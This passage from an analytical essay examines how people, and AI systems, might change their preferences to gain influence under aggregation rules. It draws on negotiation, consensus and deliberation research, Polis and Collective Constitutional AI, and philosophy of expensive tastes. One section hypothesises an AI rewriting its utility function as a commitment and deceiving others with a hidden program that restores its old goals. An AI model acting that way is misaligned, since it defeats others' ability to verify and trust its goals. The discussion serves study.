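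Experiments with AI negotiators show a similar trade-off. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent then negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer, and could walk away without a deal. The roughly 120,000 negotiations all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

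The researchers looked at two traits, warmth and dominance. Warm agents are friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, while dominant agents press their own interests. In the deals they reached, dominant agents claimed more of the value and warm agents claimed less, but warm agents reached deals more often. When several issues were at stake and the parties could trade one for another, warm agents reached enough additional deals to earn more overall.

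Figures for completed deals alone overstate how well tough agents do, because they leave out the negotiations in which an agent drove the other side away. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not assign the traits at random. They had another model, GPT-4.5, score the instructions for warmth, so the warmer instructions may also have been better in other ways. Dominance also differs from inflexibility, since an agent can argue forcefully for its owner and still take a good offer.

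*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes a way to separate these influences. Researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales, pair agents at every combination of levels, and compare the results. The paper reports no new experiment, but it cites earlier research in which people who showed anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. This fits the bargaining formulas, in which a party with worse alternatives is easier to exploit.

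Vaccaro and Curhan also expect AI agents to keep to an assigned manner more consistently than people do, staying dominant when faced with emotional appeals and starting each negotiation unaffected by the last. If they are right, an AI delegate could keep up an obstinate pose that its owner would abandon from tiredness or embarrassment, so the pose would be weaker evidence that the owner cared.

### One person who never updates

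Groups often look for agreement through discussion instead of haggling. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how this might go. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own. Person i's new opinion is

wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

where the xs are the current opinions and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone gives some weight to everyone else, their opinions converge.

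The five people setting the medical chatbot start at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. If everyone weighs all five opinions equally, they all reach 4 after one round. If the person at 8 never changes his mind and the others weigh opinions as before, the others move to 4, then 4.8, then 5.44, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each round. They are at about 7.5 after ten rounds and eventually converge on 8.

He gains even if he is only somewhat stubborn. These are the results if he gives extra weight to his own opinion and divides the rest equally among the other four:

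| Weight he gives his own opinion | His share of influence on the consensus | Final setting |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, like everyone else | 20% | 4 |
| 60% | 33% | 4.67 |
| 90% | 67% | 6.33 |
| 100% | 100% | 8 |

If the person at 3 never updated and everyone else did, the group would likewise settle on 3. Repeated averaging thus rewards inflexibility anywhere on the scale, whereas a single round of averaging rewards being far from the others. If the people at 1 and 8 both refuse to update, the other three settle at 4.5, halfway between them, and the group never agrees.

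These results follow from the arithmetic and are weak evidence of how people would behave. The main assumption is that everyone keeps giving a fifth of their attention to a man who never listens. In a real meeting, the others might soon ignore him. A program that repeatedly averaged opinions would keep counting his unless its designer had told it to ignore him, and the simplest remedy would be to average only once.

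### How many it takes to tip a group

A single holdout can draw everyone to their opinion in DeGroot's model because each opinion always has some effect. People are harder to move when they lose something by departing from the majority. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues recruited online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the two people in a pair saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name.

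The researchers then added people who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. The old name survived when these people made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the group switched when they made up about a quarter or more. In one comparison, one extra person of this kind was enough to change the outcome.

A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose people adopt a new name once at least three of their last five partners have used it. If 10% of the group always use it, someone has less than a 1% chance of meeting three or more of them in five rounds. At 25%, the chance is about 10%. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

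Groups of language models also settle on conventions in such games, and a committed minority can also overturn them, but the share needed is different. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had groups of AI agents play a similar naming game and added agents that never changed their choice. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from a few per cent to about two thirds, depending on the model and on which name the group had already adopted. There is therefore no general level below which a committed minority of AI agents can have no effect.

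Both experiments are stronger evidence than DeGroot's model because they show stubborn participants changing what others do. But participants wanted only to match their partners and had no reason to prefer one name to another. Somebody who thinks a chatbot should refuse medical questions has a reason beyond fitting in, and might hold out against a quarter of the group or against all of it. The experimenters also planted the stubborn participants, so the results do not show that anyone would become stubborn to gain influence.

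### When everyone must agree

Vetoes give a single holdout more power than any threshold does, but only some people can use that power. Suppose the chatbot stays at 0 unless all five people agree to change it. The person at 1 prefers any setting between 0 and 2 to staying at 0. The others could push her almost to 2 if she were flexible, but if she refuses everything except 1, they will accept 1 because each of them still prefers it to 0.

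The person at 8 can't do this. If he refuses everything except 8, the people at 1, 2 and 3 will prefer to stay at 0, the setting he likes least. A veto helps people who lose little if nothing changes. Someone with extreme demands needs a large change, so he is in the worst position to hold out. Schelling warned that commitments carry the same risk, because they can fix a position beyond what the other side is able to concede.

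Some procedures look for common ground without asking anyone to consent to the result. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) defines a *middle ground* between stakeholders in formal logic. Its examples use dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. One person would save 1 adult and 4 children over 2 adults, 3 children and 3 dogs, and another would save the second group. They might both accept that saving 1 adult and 4 children is at least as good as saving 2 adults and 3 children without the dogs.

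If all the stakeholders' statements are compatible, the middle ground contains all of them. Otherwise, each statement in it must follow from what at least one stakeholder said and must not contradict any single stakeholder statement. The middle ground should also be as informative as those conditions allow. George and Ozaki prove that for preferences like these, in some cases no middle ground exists, and in others there is more than one.

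The rule against contradiction works as a veto. If someone declares a strict preference for option b over option a, the middle ground cannot contain the claim that a is at least as good as b, however many people believe it. A stakeholder could therefore block a statement by asserting its opposite. She could not impose her own view this way, because anyone else could block it too. These incentives follow from George and Ozaki's definition, but their paper does not study them.

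### Multiplying agreement in Polis

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, uses a softer version of the veto. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software then sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. As Christopher Small and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), it looks for statements with support across groups by estimating how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplying these estimates together:

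(agreement in group 1) × (agreement in group 2) × …

Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If agreement in group B falls to 10%, the score falls to 0.09, a drop of 80%. If A has 80 members and B has 20, overall agreement falls much less, from 82% to 74%.

The actual formula adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes in each group, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few votes. With 80 and 20 members all voting, the score falls from 0.45 to 0.12 instead of 0.09. The correction also limits how far a tiny group can lower the score. If all 8 members of a group reject a statement, the group's estimated agreement rate is still 1/10, while for a group of 98 it would be 1/100.

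Because the groups count equally whatever their size, a vote in a small group usually matters more. When 90% of A and 50% of B agree, one member of B who switches from agreeing to disagreeing lowers the score by about 0.04, compared with about 0.006 for one member of A.

No group can use the formula to force a statement through, since the others must also agree. But it can improve a favourite's chances by withholding support from a rival. Suppose there is room for one statement, and group B likes both of these but prefers the second:

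| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Statement 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Statement 1, if B withholds support | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Statement 1 wins if everyone is honest, but statement 2 wins if enough members of B vote against statement 1. The A supporters used the same tactic when they ranked B last under the Borda count. The votes have the same effect if the members of B have really stopped accepting the compromise. Voting against every statement would achieve little, because it would lower all the scores in the same proportion and leave their order mostly unchanged.

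In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to draft a constitution, or list of principles, to guide a language model's training. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software found two opinion groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes how the organisers used the multiplied scores to choose statements, turned these into principles and trained a model on them. Statements that one group liked and the other rejected were therefore unlikely to influence the model.

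The formula and its role in the project are documented, but the idea that it gives groups a reason to refuse compromises is inferred from the arithmetic, and the project did not test whether anyone acted on it. A participant would have found it hard to do so alone, since she could not know which group the software would put her in or how close two statements' scores would be. An organised campaign would face fewer obstacles. Its members would vote alike, so the software might treat them as a separate opinion group and multiply their agreement with that of the other groups.

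### How the Habermas Machine treats holdouts

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, presents the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule, combines the predicted rankings to pick a statement. Members then write criticisms of it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

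The Schulze method is a Condorcet method, based on head-to-head majority votes, so a holdout who dislikes all the drafts can't veto them. She has only one ballot, and ranking the least bad draft low on it can only make that draft less likely to beat the others.

Her written criticism could have more influence, because the language model reads it when it drafts the revision. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements included points from dissenters while respecting the majority's position. Participants generally preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together after the process.

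The experiments show that dissenters can affect the text, but they do not show that refusing to compromise gets them more than a reasonable objection would. The participants were discussing public questions in a study and had little to gain by exaggerating their objections. If a company used the system to write an AI's objective, some participants might learn to object to every draft in the hope that the next would suit them better. With a fixed number of revisions, this could succeed only to the extent that the language model revised the text in their favor. If the company instead kept revising until nobody objected, every participant would have a veto.

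## From a false report to a changed preference

Many aggregation rules let people gain by misreporting. The argument that such rules also give people a reason to adopt new preferences relies on five premises:

1. The rule would give someone a result that she now prefers if it received different preferences from her.
2. The rule responds to the preferences she holds, not only to what she says.
3. She can come to hold the different preferences.
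4. Judged by her present values, the gain is greater than the cost of living with the new ones and acting on them.
5. Other people don't cancel the gain by changing too.

Let v be her present preferences, v′ the new ones and w everyone else's, and let f(v, w) be the result that the rule returns. If u is her present utility function and c is the cost of changing, she gains by changing when

u(f(v′, w)) − u(f(v, w)) > c

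The left side is also what she would gain from a successful lie. Under a strategyproof rule this gain is never positive, so by her present values she has no reason to adopt a preference in order to influence the result. If the rule is manipulable, the gain is sometimes positive, and whether she has such a reason then depends on the other premises.

### A change of heart is slower than a lie

A voter can decide how to misreport on the day of the vote, when she knows roughly what everyone else will do. Changing what she wants may take years, so she would have to guess which preference will be useful later. Under plurality voting, it can help to misreport towards the centre in one election and away from it in the next, depending on which options can win, so a lasting change of values is a poor way to exploit such a rule.

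Other rules reward the same distortion almost every time. If a rule averages people's ideal points, someone who usually finds the result too low gains by wanting more, whatever the others' exact positions. If two parties divide a single good by the Nash solution, each gains by being harder to satisfy. Training on pairwise choices gives consistent labellers more influence on every question. Adopting the distorted preference as one's own is most plausible under rules like these, because a person can benefit from it while knowing little about anyone else.

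### Rules that respond to what people hold

If a rule accepts whatever people report, they lose less by lying about their preferences than by changing them. Changing them becomes attractive when a designer can catch liars. Suppose a successful lie gives someone 10 units of utility, getting caught lowers her utility by 5, and actually changing her preferences lowers it by 6.

| Chance of catching a lie | Expected gain from lying | Gain from changing |
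|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 1 | 4 |

In this example, a designer who raises the chance of detection from 20% to 60% stops the lie but makes adoption the better choice.

Some institutions never ask people to report their preferences. Courts, for instance, often judge conduct by a community's standards, as when they decide whether a driver acted as a reasonable person would. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) represents each person's standard as a range of acceptable actions and studies rules that combine the limits of these ranges. Suppose that, on a scale from political left to right, one person accepts chatbot answers from 2 to 4, another from 3 to 6, and a third from 1 to 5. One of the paper's rules takes the second-lowest lower limit and the second-highest upper limit, which gives a community standard of 2 to 5.

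Suppose the person who accepts 3 to 6 wants the community's lower limit to be 3. If she comes to reject everything below 4.5, the community's limit stays at 2. If the rule averaged everyone's lower limits instead, her change would raise the community's limit from 2 to 2.5.

Miller considers strategic reporting mostly irrelevant to courts, since people don't report their standards to courts directly. But Miller adds that people may sometimes be able to change their standards to affect a future community standard. The example is customary international law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law. States often worry about how the standards they declare today will shape that law in the long run. Miller makes this point in passing and gives no evidence of how often it happens, and a state's declared standard may differ from what its officials believe. But this is harder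 to fake than a ballot, because a state that wants to change a custom usually has to act on its declared standard for years.

The same is true of an AI system that infers preferences from behaviour. To mislead it, someone would have to keep acting as if she wanted something else, which might change what she wants.

### People come to believe what their role requires

Few people can start wanting something just by deciding to. For people who wished to believe in God but could not, the philosopher Blaise Pascal advised behaving as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. Experiments on bargaining and debate suggest that arguing for a position can similarly lead people to adopt it, and much faster.

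In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people bargained over a deal while a strike cost both sides money. Their judgements of what was fair were biased towards their own side.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found a similar bias in a mock lawsuit. They assigned 98 business students to be plaintiffs or defendants in a $100,000 claim over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the plaintiff got the amount that a real judge had chosen after reading the same file. Before negotiating, the students guessed that amount and earned a reward if they came close.

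Half the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiffs' guess minus defendants' guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The students without a list had adopted beliefs that suited their side, even though accurate guesses paid better and disagreement was expensive. This supports the claim that people's views can change, but it doesn't show that profit is the reason. The students' role seems to have been enough to change their views. A designer therefore can't rely on people to keep their original views just because changing them would be unprofitable.

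Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. That fits the success of the lists, which made students consider evidence they had neglected. In the group's earlier research, warning people about the bias did not help, because they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. A designer could ask stakeholders to list the weaknesses in their own position before recording their preferences, but shouldn't count on an effect as large as the study's, which came from only 49 pairs.

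Students in a mock lawsuit may be unusually easy to sway. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied practised persuaders instead. They surveyed 473 people from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before speaking, they answered three kinds of question:

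- How likely is a particular fact that would help one side? For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, one question was whether more than 35% of British respondents to a survey thought that the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
- How likely is the side supporting the motion to win most of the debates in other rooms?
- How would you divide a sum between a neutral charity and one that favours a side of the motion?

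The debaters could win money for accurate answers to the first two, and the charities received real donations. This is how far the answers of the two sides differed:

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

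The gap in donations before the debate was not statistically significant. The apparent rise in confidence is partly due to a change in the sample, because the researchers repeated that question only at the two online competitions, where the gap started at 6.9 points.

The debaters' views did not converge after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as just after the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much misplaced confidence.

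These effects are modest, averaging about 21% of the size of those in comparable laboratory studies, so the laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. When other researchers repeated a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment, they found an effect roughly half as large as the original.

The debaters were not trying to change their minds, but Schwardmann and colleagues found some evidence that believing in their assigned side helped them. Those whose beliefs happened to suit that side scored higher with the judges. Someone who has to argue for a position every week may therefore have a reason to believe it, in addition to a tendency to do so.

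There is stronger evidence that arguing for a position changes people's beliefs than that it changes their desires. The debaters' donations depended more on their own politics, which shifted donations by 0.38 steps before the debate, than on the side they had drawn. An afternoon of argument may not change people's basic aims, but it can still change their preferences about an AI system, because those depend partly on what they believe it will do. A woman who argues for a cautious medical chatbot may come to believe that chatbots often get doses wrong. She will then really want a more cautious one, even though she cares about patients as much as before.

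### One person among billions

A false report changes only what the rule receives, but a changed preference also affects other things a person does. Someone who adopts a stricter view of AI to move an average may then vote for stricter politicians, give money to their campaigns and quarrel with her friends. All of these effects could be bad by her present values.

The gain is usually tiny. Suppose a rule averages the ideal points of 8 billion people on a scale from 0 to 100. If one person comes to want a setting 20 points higher, the result rises by

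20 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000000025 points

If a person cares only about how the system treats her, almost any drawback of changing her preferences would outweigh the benefit to her. Under a rule such as majority voting, the change would usually have no effect, but there is a very small chance that it would have a large one.

The objection is weaker if she cares about what happens to everyone. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this point about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). One vote is less likely to decide a larger election, but the result affects more people, so the expected benefit to others need not shrink. The same applies to the average. If she thinks each extra point would be worth $1 to each of the 8 billion people, her change is worth $20 to them in total, and hardly anyone would alter their convictions for that. If she thinks each point would be worth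 $1,000 per person, the total is $20,000, and someone devoted to a cause might consider it.

For most people, though, the incentive only matters when many others change with them or when the group is small:

| Who comes to want 20 points more | Rise in the average |
|---|---|
| One person in 8 billion | 0.0000000025 |
| A movement of one million people in 8 billion | 0.0025 |
| A tenth of all people | 2 |
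| One state in a body of 200 | 0.1 |
| One member of a panel of ten | 2 |

The incentive therefore mainly affects organised groups, members of small bodies and leaders. A leader can also persuade her followers to want more while privately keeping her old views, as Schelling's union officials did before wage talks. She then gets the extra influence, but only her followers have to live with the new preferences.

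### Sending someone tougher instead

People who want the influence of a different preference can choose a representative who already has it instead of acquiring it themselves. Voters in countries with coalition governments may do this. Suppose a voter's ideal point is 6 on a scale from left to right. The next government will be an equal coalition between a party at 4 and either a party at 6 or a party at 8, whichever gets more votes. The government will settle at 5 if the party at 6 joins, and at 6, her ideal point, if the party at 8 joins. She should therefore vote for the party at 8, even though it is more extreme than she is.

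The political scientist Orit Kedar (2005) tested this idea in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, using data from Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. She found that voters often compensate when power-sharing dilutes their votes, and that how much they do so depends on a country's institutions. These voters resemble people who exaggerate their preferences when a rule averages everyone's reports. They want a moderate result but support an extreme party because they expect others to pull the result back toward the middle.

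Moderate voters who support extreme parties tactically might not stay moderate. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters often choose a politician for reasons other than policy and then adopt that politician's policy views. If tactical voters do the same, those who vote for a party more extreme than they are could come to share its views. This is an inference, since Lenz was not studying tactical voters.

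A representative's preferences matter even more in bargaining. Suppose two towns are considering a flood barrier that costs 10 units and is worth 8 to each town. They split the cost so that both delegates gain equally by their own valuations, and they build nothing if those valuations add up to less than the cost.

| Value to North's delegate | Value to South's delegate | North pays | South pays | North's true gain | South's true gain |
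|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | No barrier | No barrier | 0 | 0 |

North gains by sending someone who cares less about floods than its residents do. If South does the same, both towns lose a barrier they wanted.

The economist Bård Harstad argued in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (2010) that the voting rule can reverse this incentive. If every district must agree to a project, a reluctant delegate can extract better terms, so voters have more reason to choose one. If a majority is enough, the other delegates can leave a reluctant one out of their coalition and still make his district contribute, so voters may prefer someone enthusiastic.

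With human representatives, voters have to find a politician who really holds the useful view. The owner of an AI representative could set the value of the barrier to 4 without holding that value themselves or persuading anyone else to hold it. Inspecting the representative would not reveal a lie, because it really does assign 4 to the barrier. To detect the change, a designer would have to compare the representative's preferences with its owner's.

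### An AI that changes its own utility function

An AI system might make such a change itself, though it would normally have a good reason not to. If it judges new goals by its current ones, the new goals will usually look worse, because it would stop pursuing the current ones. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that an AI could gain by altering its utility function and showing the result to an opponent. For example, it might add a term that favours revenge even when revenge would set back its other goals, so that others would be afraid to attack it.

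An AI can gain more by changing its goals than by keeping them and behaving as if they had changed, because other parties respond to the goals themselves. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 hours of computing time and will get none if they disagree. One of them rewrites its utility function so that it prefers getting nothing to any share below 70 hours, and lets the other inspect the code. The other does best to accept 30. A promise to refuse less than 70 would be unconvincing, because an AI with ordinary goals would rather have 30 than nothing.

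So an AI gains in this way only if it depends on how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. An AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no need to change. An AI that wanted others to trust the change might make its code easier to read. But it would do even better by fooling them, perhaps with a hidden program that restored its old goals after the deal. The others would therefore have reason to search for such a program and to doubt any change they could not verify.

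A series of changes can also turn out badly by the original standard, even if each one looks like an improvement when it is made. Suppose one AI cares only about hospitals and another only about schools. Acting alone, each can secure 10 units of what it wants. They agree to adopt a shared utility function that gives each goal half the weight, and together they can then secure 12 units of each. Later a third party offers them 40 units of schools if they abandon hospitals. Under the shared function, the offer is worth 20 and the existing arrangement is worth 12, so both accept, and the AI that originally cared only about hospitals ends up with none.

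It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that was worse for hospitals. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it, because it would still have been acting on its original goal. Adopting a preference therefore also risks whatever the new preference may lead to next, which is hard for a person or an AI to predict.

### Whether tough preferences spread

Preferences can also spread without anyone deciding to acquire them, if those who have them do better and others copy them. Suppose people meet in pairs to divide something worth 1. Flexible people split it equally with each other. Tough people refuse anything below 0.6.

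If everyone can see who is tough, a flexible person accepts 0.4 from a tough one, and two tough people reach no deal. While tough people are rare, they average almost 0.6 and flexible people about 0.5, so the number of tough people grows. They then meet each other more often, and their advantage shrinks until it disappears when they make up a fifth of the group. At that point both types average 0.48, less than the 0.5 everyone got at the start.

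If nobody can see who is tough, flexible people keep asking for half. A rare tough person then reaches no deals and gets nothing, so toughness dies out.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) analyses this kind of selection in general. In their model, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If people can't see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must also be an equilibrium for people who care only about material payoffs, so unusual preferences bring no lasting advantage.

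When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no strategy would give a pair a better result if both people followed it. The group in which a fifth of people are tough is not efficient. Newcomers could invade it by treating the existing types as those types treat each other, while sharing equally among themselves. Toughness is an advantage only when others can see it, but visibility also lets cooperative people recognise each other and replace the tough ones.

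Such a recovery could take a long time, and some distortions may survive. Steffen Huck, Georg Kirchsteiger and Jörg Oechssler found in *Learning to Like What You Have* (2005) that selection can favour people who overvalue their own possessions, because this helps them in trades. Such changes might take generations among humans, but selection could work much faster among AI representatives, because their owners could copy last week's most successful instructions. A designer who publishes every representative's utility function to prevent lying would also create the conditions in which toughness can spread.

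### Changing other people's values

For someone who wants to influence an AI system, the most practical course may be to change other people. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines this possibility. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that alters society's combined values so that the person responsible gets a result they prefer. He classifies such actions by what they affect and by whether they happen when designers build the system or when it is in use:

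| What the action affects | Building the system | Using the system |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, or whose values count | Counting only allies | Killing rivals |
| Measurement, or how the system obtains each person's values | Asking loaded questions | Forcing rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation, or how the system combines values | Drawing group boundaries to favour one side | None |

In this scheme, changing people's values counts as manipulating measurement. The category includes propaganda and "re-education", but also honest argument and the teaching of ethics, which Baum thinks we should encourage. Calling a change manipulation therefore does not imply that the new values are illegitimate.

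Baum says little about people who change their own values to gain influence. His only example of people manipulating their own measured values is tactical voting, which is misreporting. Adopting a preference to gain influence would fit in the same row of the table, because it also changes what the system measures, not how the system combines those measurements. But unlike a tactical voter, who keeps her old values, someone who adopts a preference really holds it.

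Baum bases the categories on human history, including voter suppression, genocide and sham elections, and does not estimate how likely each is with AI. He notes that few AI systems outside research yet combine a society's values, and he expects more aggressive attempts at manipulation if such systems become powerful. If AI systems counted as stakeholders, someone who found a way to alter one widely copied system could alter the values of every copy at once.

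Changing other people's values avoids two of the main obstacles to changing one's own. A campaign can reach millions of people, so it can have a noticeable effect on the result, and the campaigner doesn't have to live with the new values. The people whose values change may never have thought about the aggregation rule.

### When everyone changes

If opposing groups change their preferences by the same amount, the changes may cancel out. Suppose one camp wants 20% of an AI system's research time to go to medicine, an equally large camp wants 80%, and the system uses the average. Each camp's loss is the distance between that average and what the camp originally wanted, plus 5 points if it adopts a view 20 points more extreme.

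| | Time for medicine | Loss to the 20% camp | Loss to the 80% camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither camp changes | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Only the 80% camp changes | 60% | 40 | 25 |
| Both camps change | 50% | 35 | 35 |

If both camps change, the result stays where it was and both are worse off. But each camp still does better by changing, whatever the other does. By changing, the 20% camp reduces its loss from 40 to 35 if the 80% camp also changes, and from 30 to 25 if the 80% camp doesn't. So the argument needs the premise that others won't cancel the gain to show that a camp will end up better off, but not to show that it has a reason to change.

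The camps could agree to stay as they are, but the agreement would be hard to enforce because neither could easily tell whether the other's members had become more extreme in response to the rule, to new evidence or to their own speeches. The camps are also unlikely to change by the same amount. A disciplined movement can shift its members' views, while people who have never organised, or never heard of the rule, keep their views and lose influence.

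## Whether preferences acquired for influence should count

Someone who has fully adopted a preference in order to gain influence reports it truthfully, so a designer who wants to ignore the preference has to object to how she acquired it. Philosophers have debated a similar objection since the 1980s, when discussing whether society owes more to people who have made themselves hard to satisfy.

### Cultivating expensive tastes

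The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the problem in 1981 as an argument against equality of welfare. By his definition, which Arneson quotes in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, this ideal requires a society to transfer resources until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal. Dworkin imagined a man, Louis, who starts with as much welfare as everyone else and then trains himself to like plovers' eggs and old claret. His income no longer satisfies him, so equality of welfare requires other people to give him more.

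Suppose Louis and Mary share 90 units of money, and each unit gives either of them 1 unit of welfare. After Louis acquires his new taste, each unit of money gives him only half as much welfare.

| | Louis's money | Mary's money | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| After | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Dworkin thought it unfair to make Mary pay, because Louis already had a fair share of resources. He argued that welfare can't explain the unfairness, since she and Louis have equal welfare in both rows. He concluded that a just society should equalise resources. Course notes from Pomona College describe his method, an auction designed so that nobody envies anyone else's share. Louis can still buy claret if he gives up other things. The auction is close to the equal-income market that relative utilitarianism can produce when everyone misreports, so it too doesn't help when people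 must share one objective.

Among rules for AI, those that help whoever is worst off, such as MaxMin-RLHF, come closest to equality of welfare. They would give the same help to a labeller who really came to hate the compromise as to one who pretended to. A plain sum of utilities would do the opposite and leave Louis with nothing. Mary would get all 90 units once money does more good in her hands, for the same reason that the sum favours a utility monster.

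Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that choosing an expensive taste seems irrational and that people's reasons for doing so could affect how we should treat them. Louis's taste leaves him with 30 units of welfare instead of 45, so it is unclear why he would choose it. Someone who adopts a preference to gain influence has a clearer reason. By Louis's original standards, 60 units of money would be better than 45. If he acquired the taste to get that money, Mary has more to complain about than if he had only wanted to appreciate wine.

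### Who should pay for a preference

The philosopher John Rawls compared someone who is content with milk, bread and beans to someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He held that people are responsible for what they want, because they can adjust it to the share they can reasonably expect. He therefore thought the second person has no claim to a larger income, even if that person never chose their tastes.

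Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, replied that choice is what matters. He compared two people who both need twice the usual resources to reach ordinary welfare. One buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. The other needs kidney dialysis. Cohen thought the first would be exploiting other people if they had to pay for him, while the second is unlucky. Many cases are harder to judge, and it is often unclear, for example, whether we should blame grumpy people for being difficult to cheer up or pity them.

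Cohen also thought Rawls's position was hard to reconcile with Rawls's own views on effort. Rawls doubted that people deserve credit for working hard, because the capacity for effort depends partly on luck. The capacity to restrain one's tastes may depend on luck too.

Under Cohen's test, a designer could discount a preference that someone deliberately adopted for influence. But people often acquire useful preferences without meaning to, as the debaters did when they came to believe in the side they had drawn. A campaigner's followers may also not know that their new views give her more influence. Cohen's test would count all of these preferences in full, so the campaigner would keep the added influence.

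*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) explains how Cohen later changed his position. He first clarified that compensation depends on whether people are responsible for their tastes being *expensive*. In Knight's example, Steve and Harry have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a £10 steak, while Harry gets 50 units from five £2 hamburgers. Steve deliberately cultivated his taste for steak when it also cost £2, and he could not have foreseen the price rise, so Cohen would compensate him. By the same reasoning, a woman who came to want a cautious medical chatbot before anyone had proposed combining people's values would not be responsible for the influence her preference later gave her.

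The larger change came in 2004, when Cohen distinguished tastes that rest on a judgement of value from mere likings, such as his own for Diet Coke. He argued that it is unreasonable to expect people to avoid or give up a taste they believe in, because that would alienate them from something deep in themselves, and that they should therefore get compensation even if they chose the taste. Dworkin, by contrast, had thought that people should bear the cost of tastes they identify with, and that only those who wish they were free of a craving have a claim to help.

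Knight argues that Cohen's reasoning applies only if the judgement came before the taste. If someone develops a taste she doesn't believe in and identifies with it later, she could reasonably have been expected not to develop it, so she should still bear its cost. Similarly, if the man who demands 12 units as a tactic comes to believe in the demand some years later, his sincerity would not excuse having adopted it as a tactic.

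But Knight also doubts Cohen can maintain the distinction. Anyone who deliberately cultivates a taste has some reason for it. Even a man who picks his drinks by rolling dice, and so comes to like Diet Coke, may believe in living by the dice. He would have to act against that belief to refuse the drink. Likewise, a campaigner might train herself to want 12 units because she is convinced patients need the 6 she expects to get. If it is wrong to ask people to act against their values, we would have to excuse her and almost everyone else who adopts a preference on purpose.

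A designer who used any of these tests would also have to find out why people want what they want. Cohen mentions the objection that equalising welfare would require intolerable surveillance, with officials asking people whether they were unusually happy today. Investigating the history of everyone's preferences would be even more intrusive, and the investigators would have great power over the result. People would have a reason to hide their motives, or to avoid learning how the rule works so that they could honestly deny having acquired a preference to gain influence.

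### Hostile preferences and modest ones

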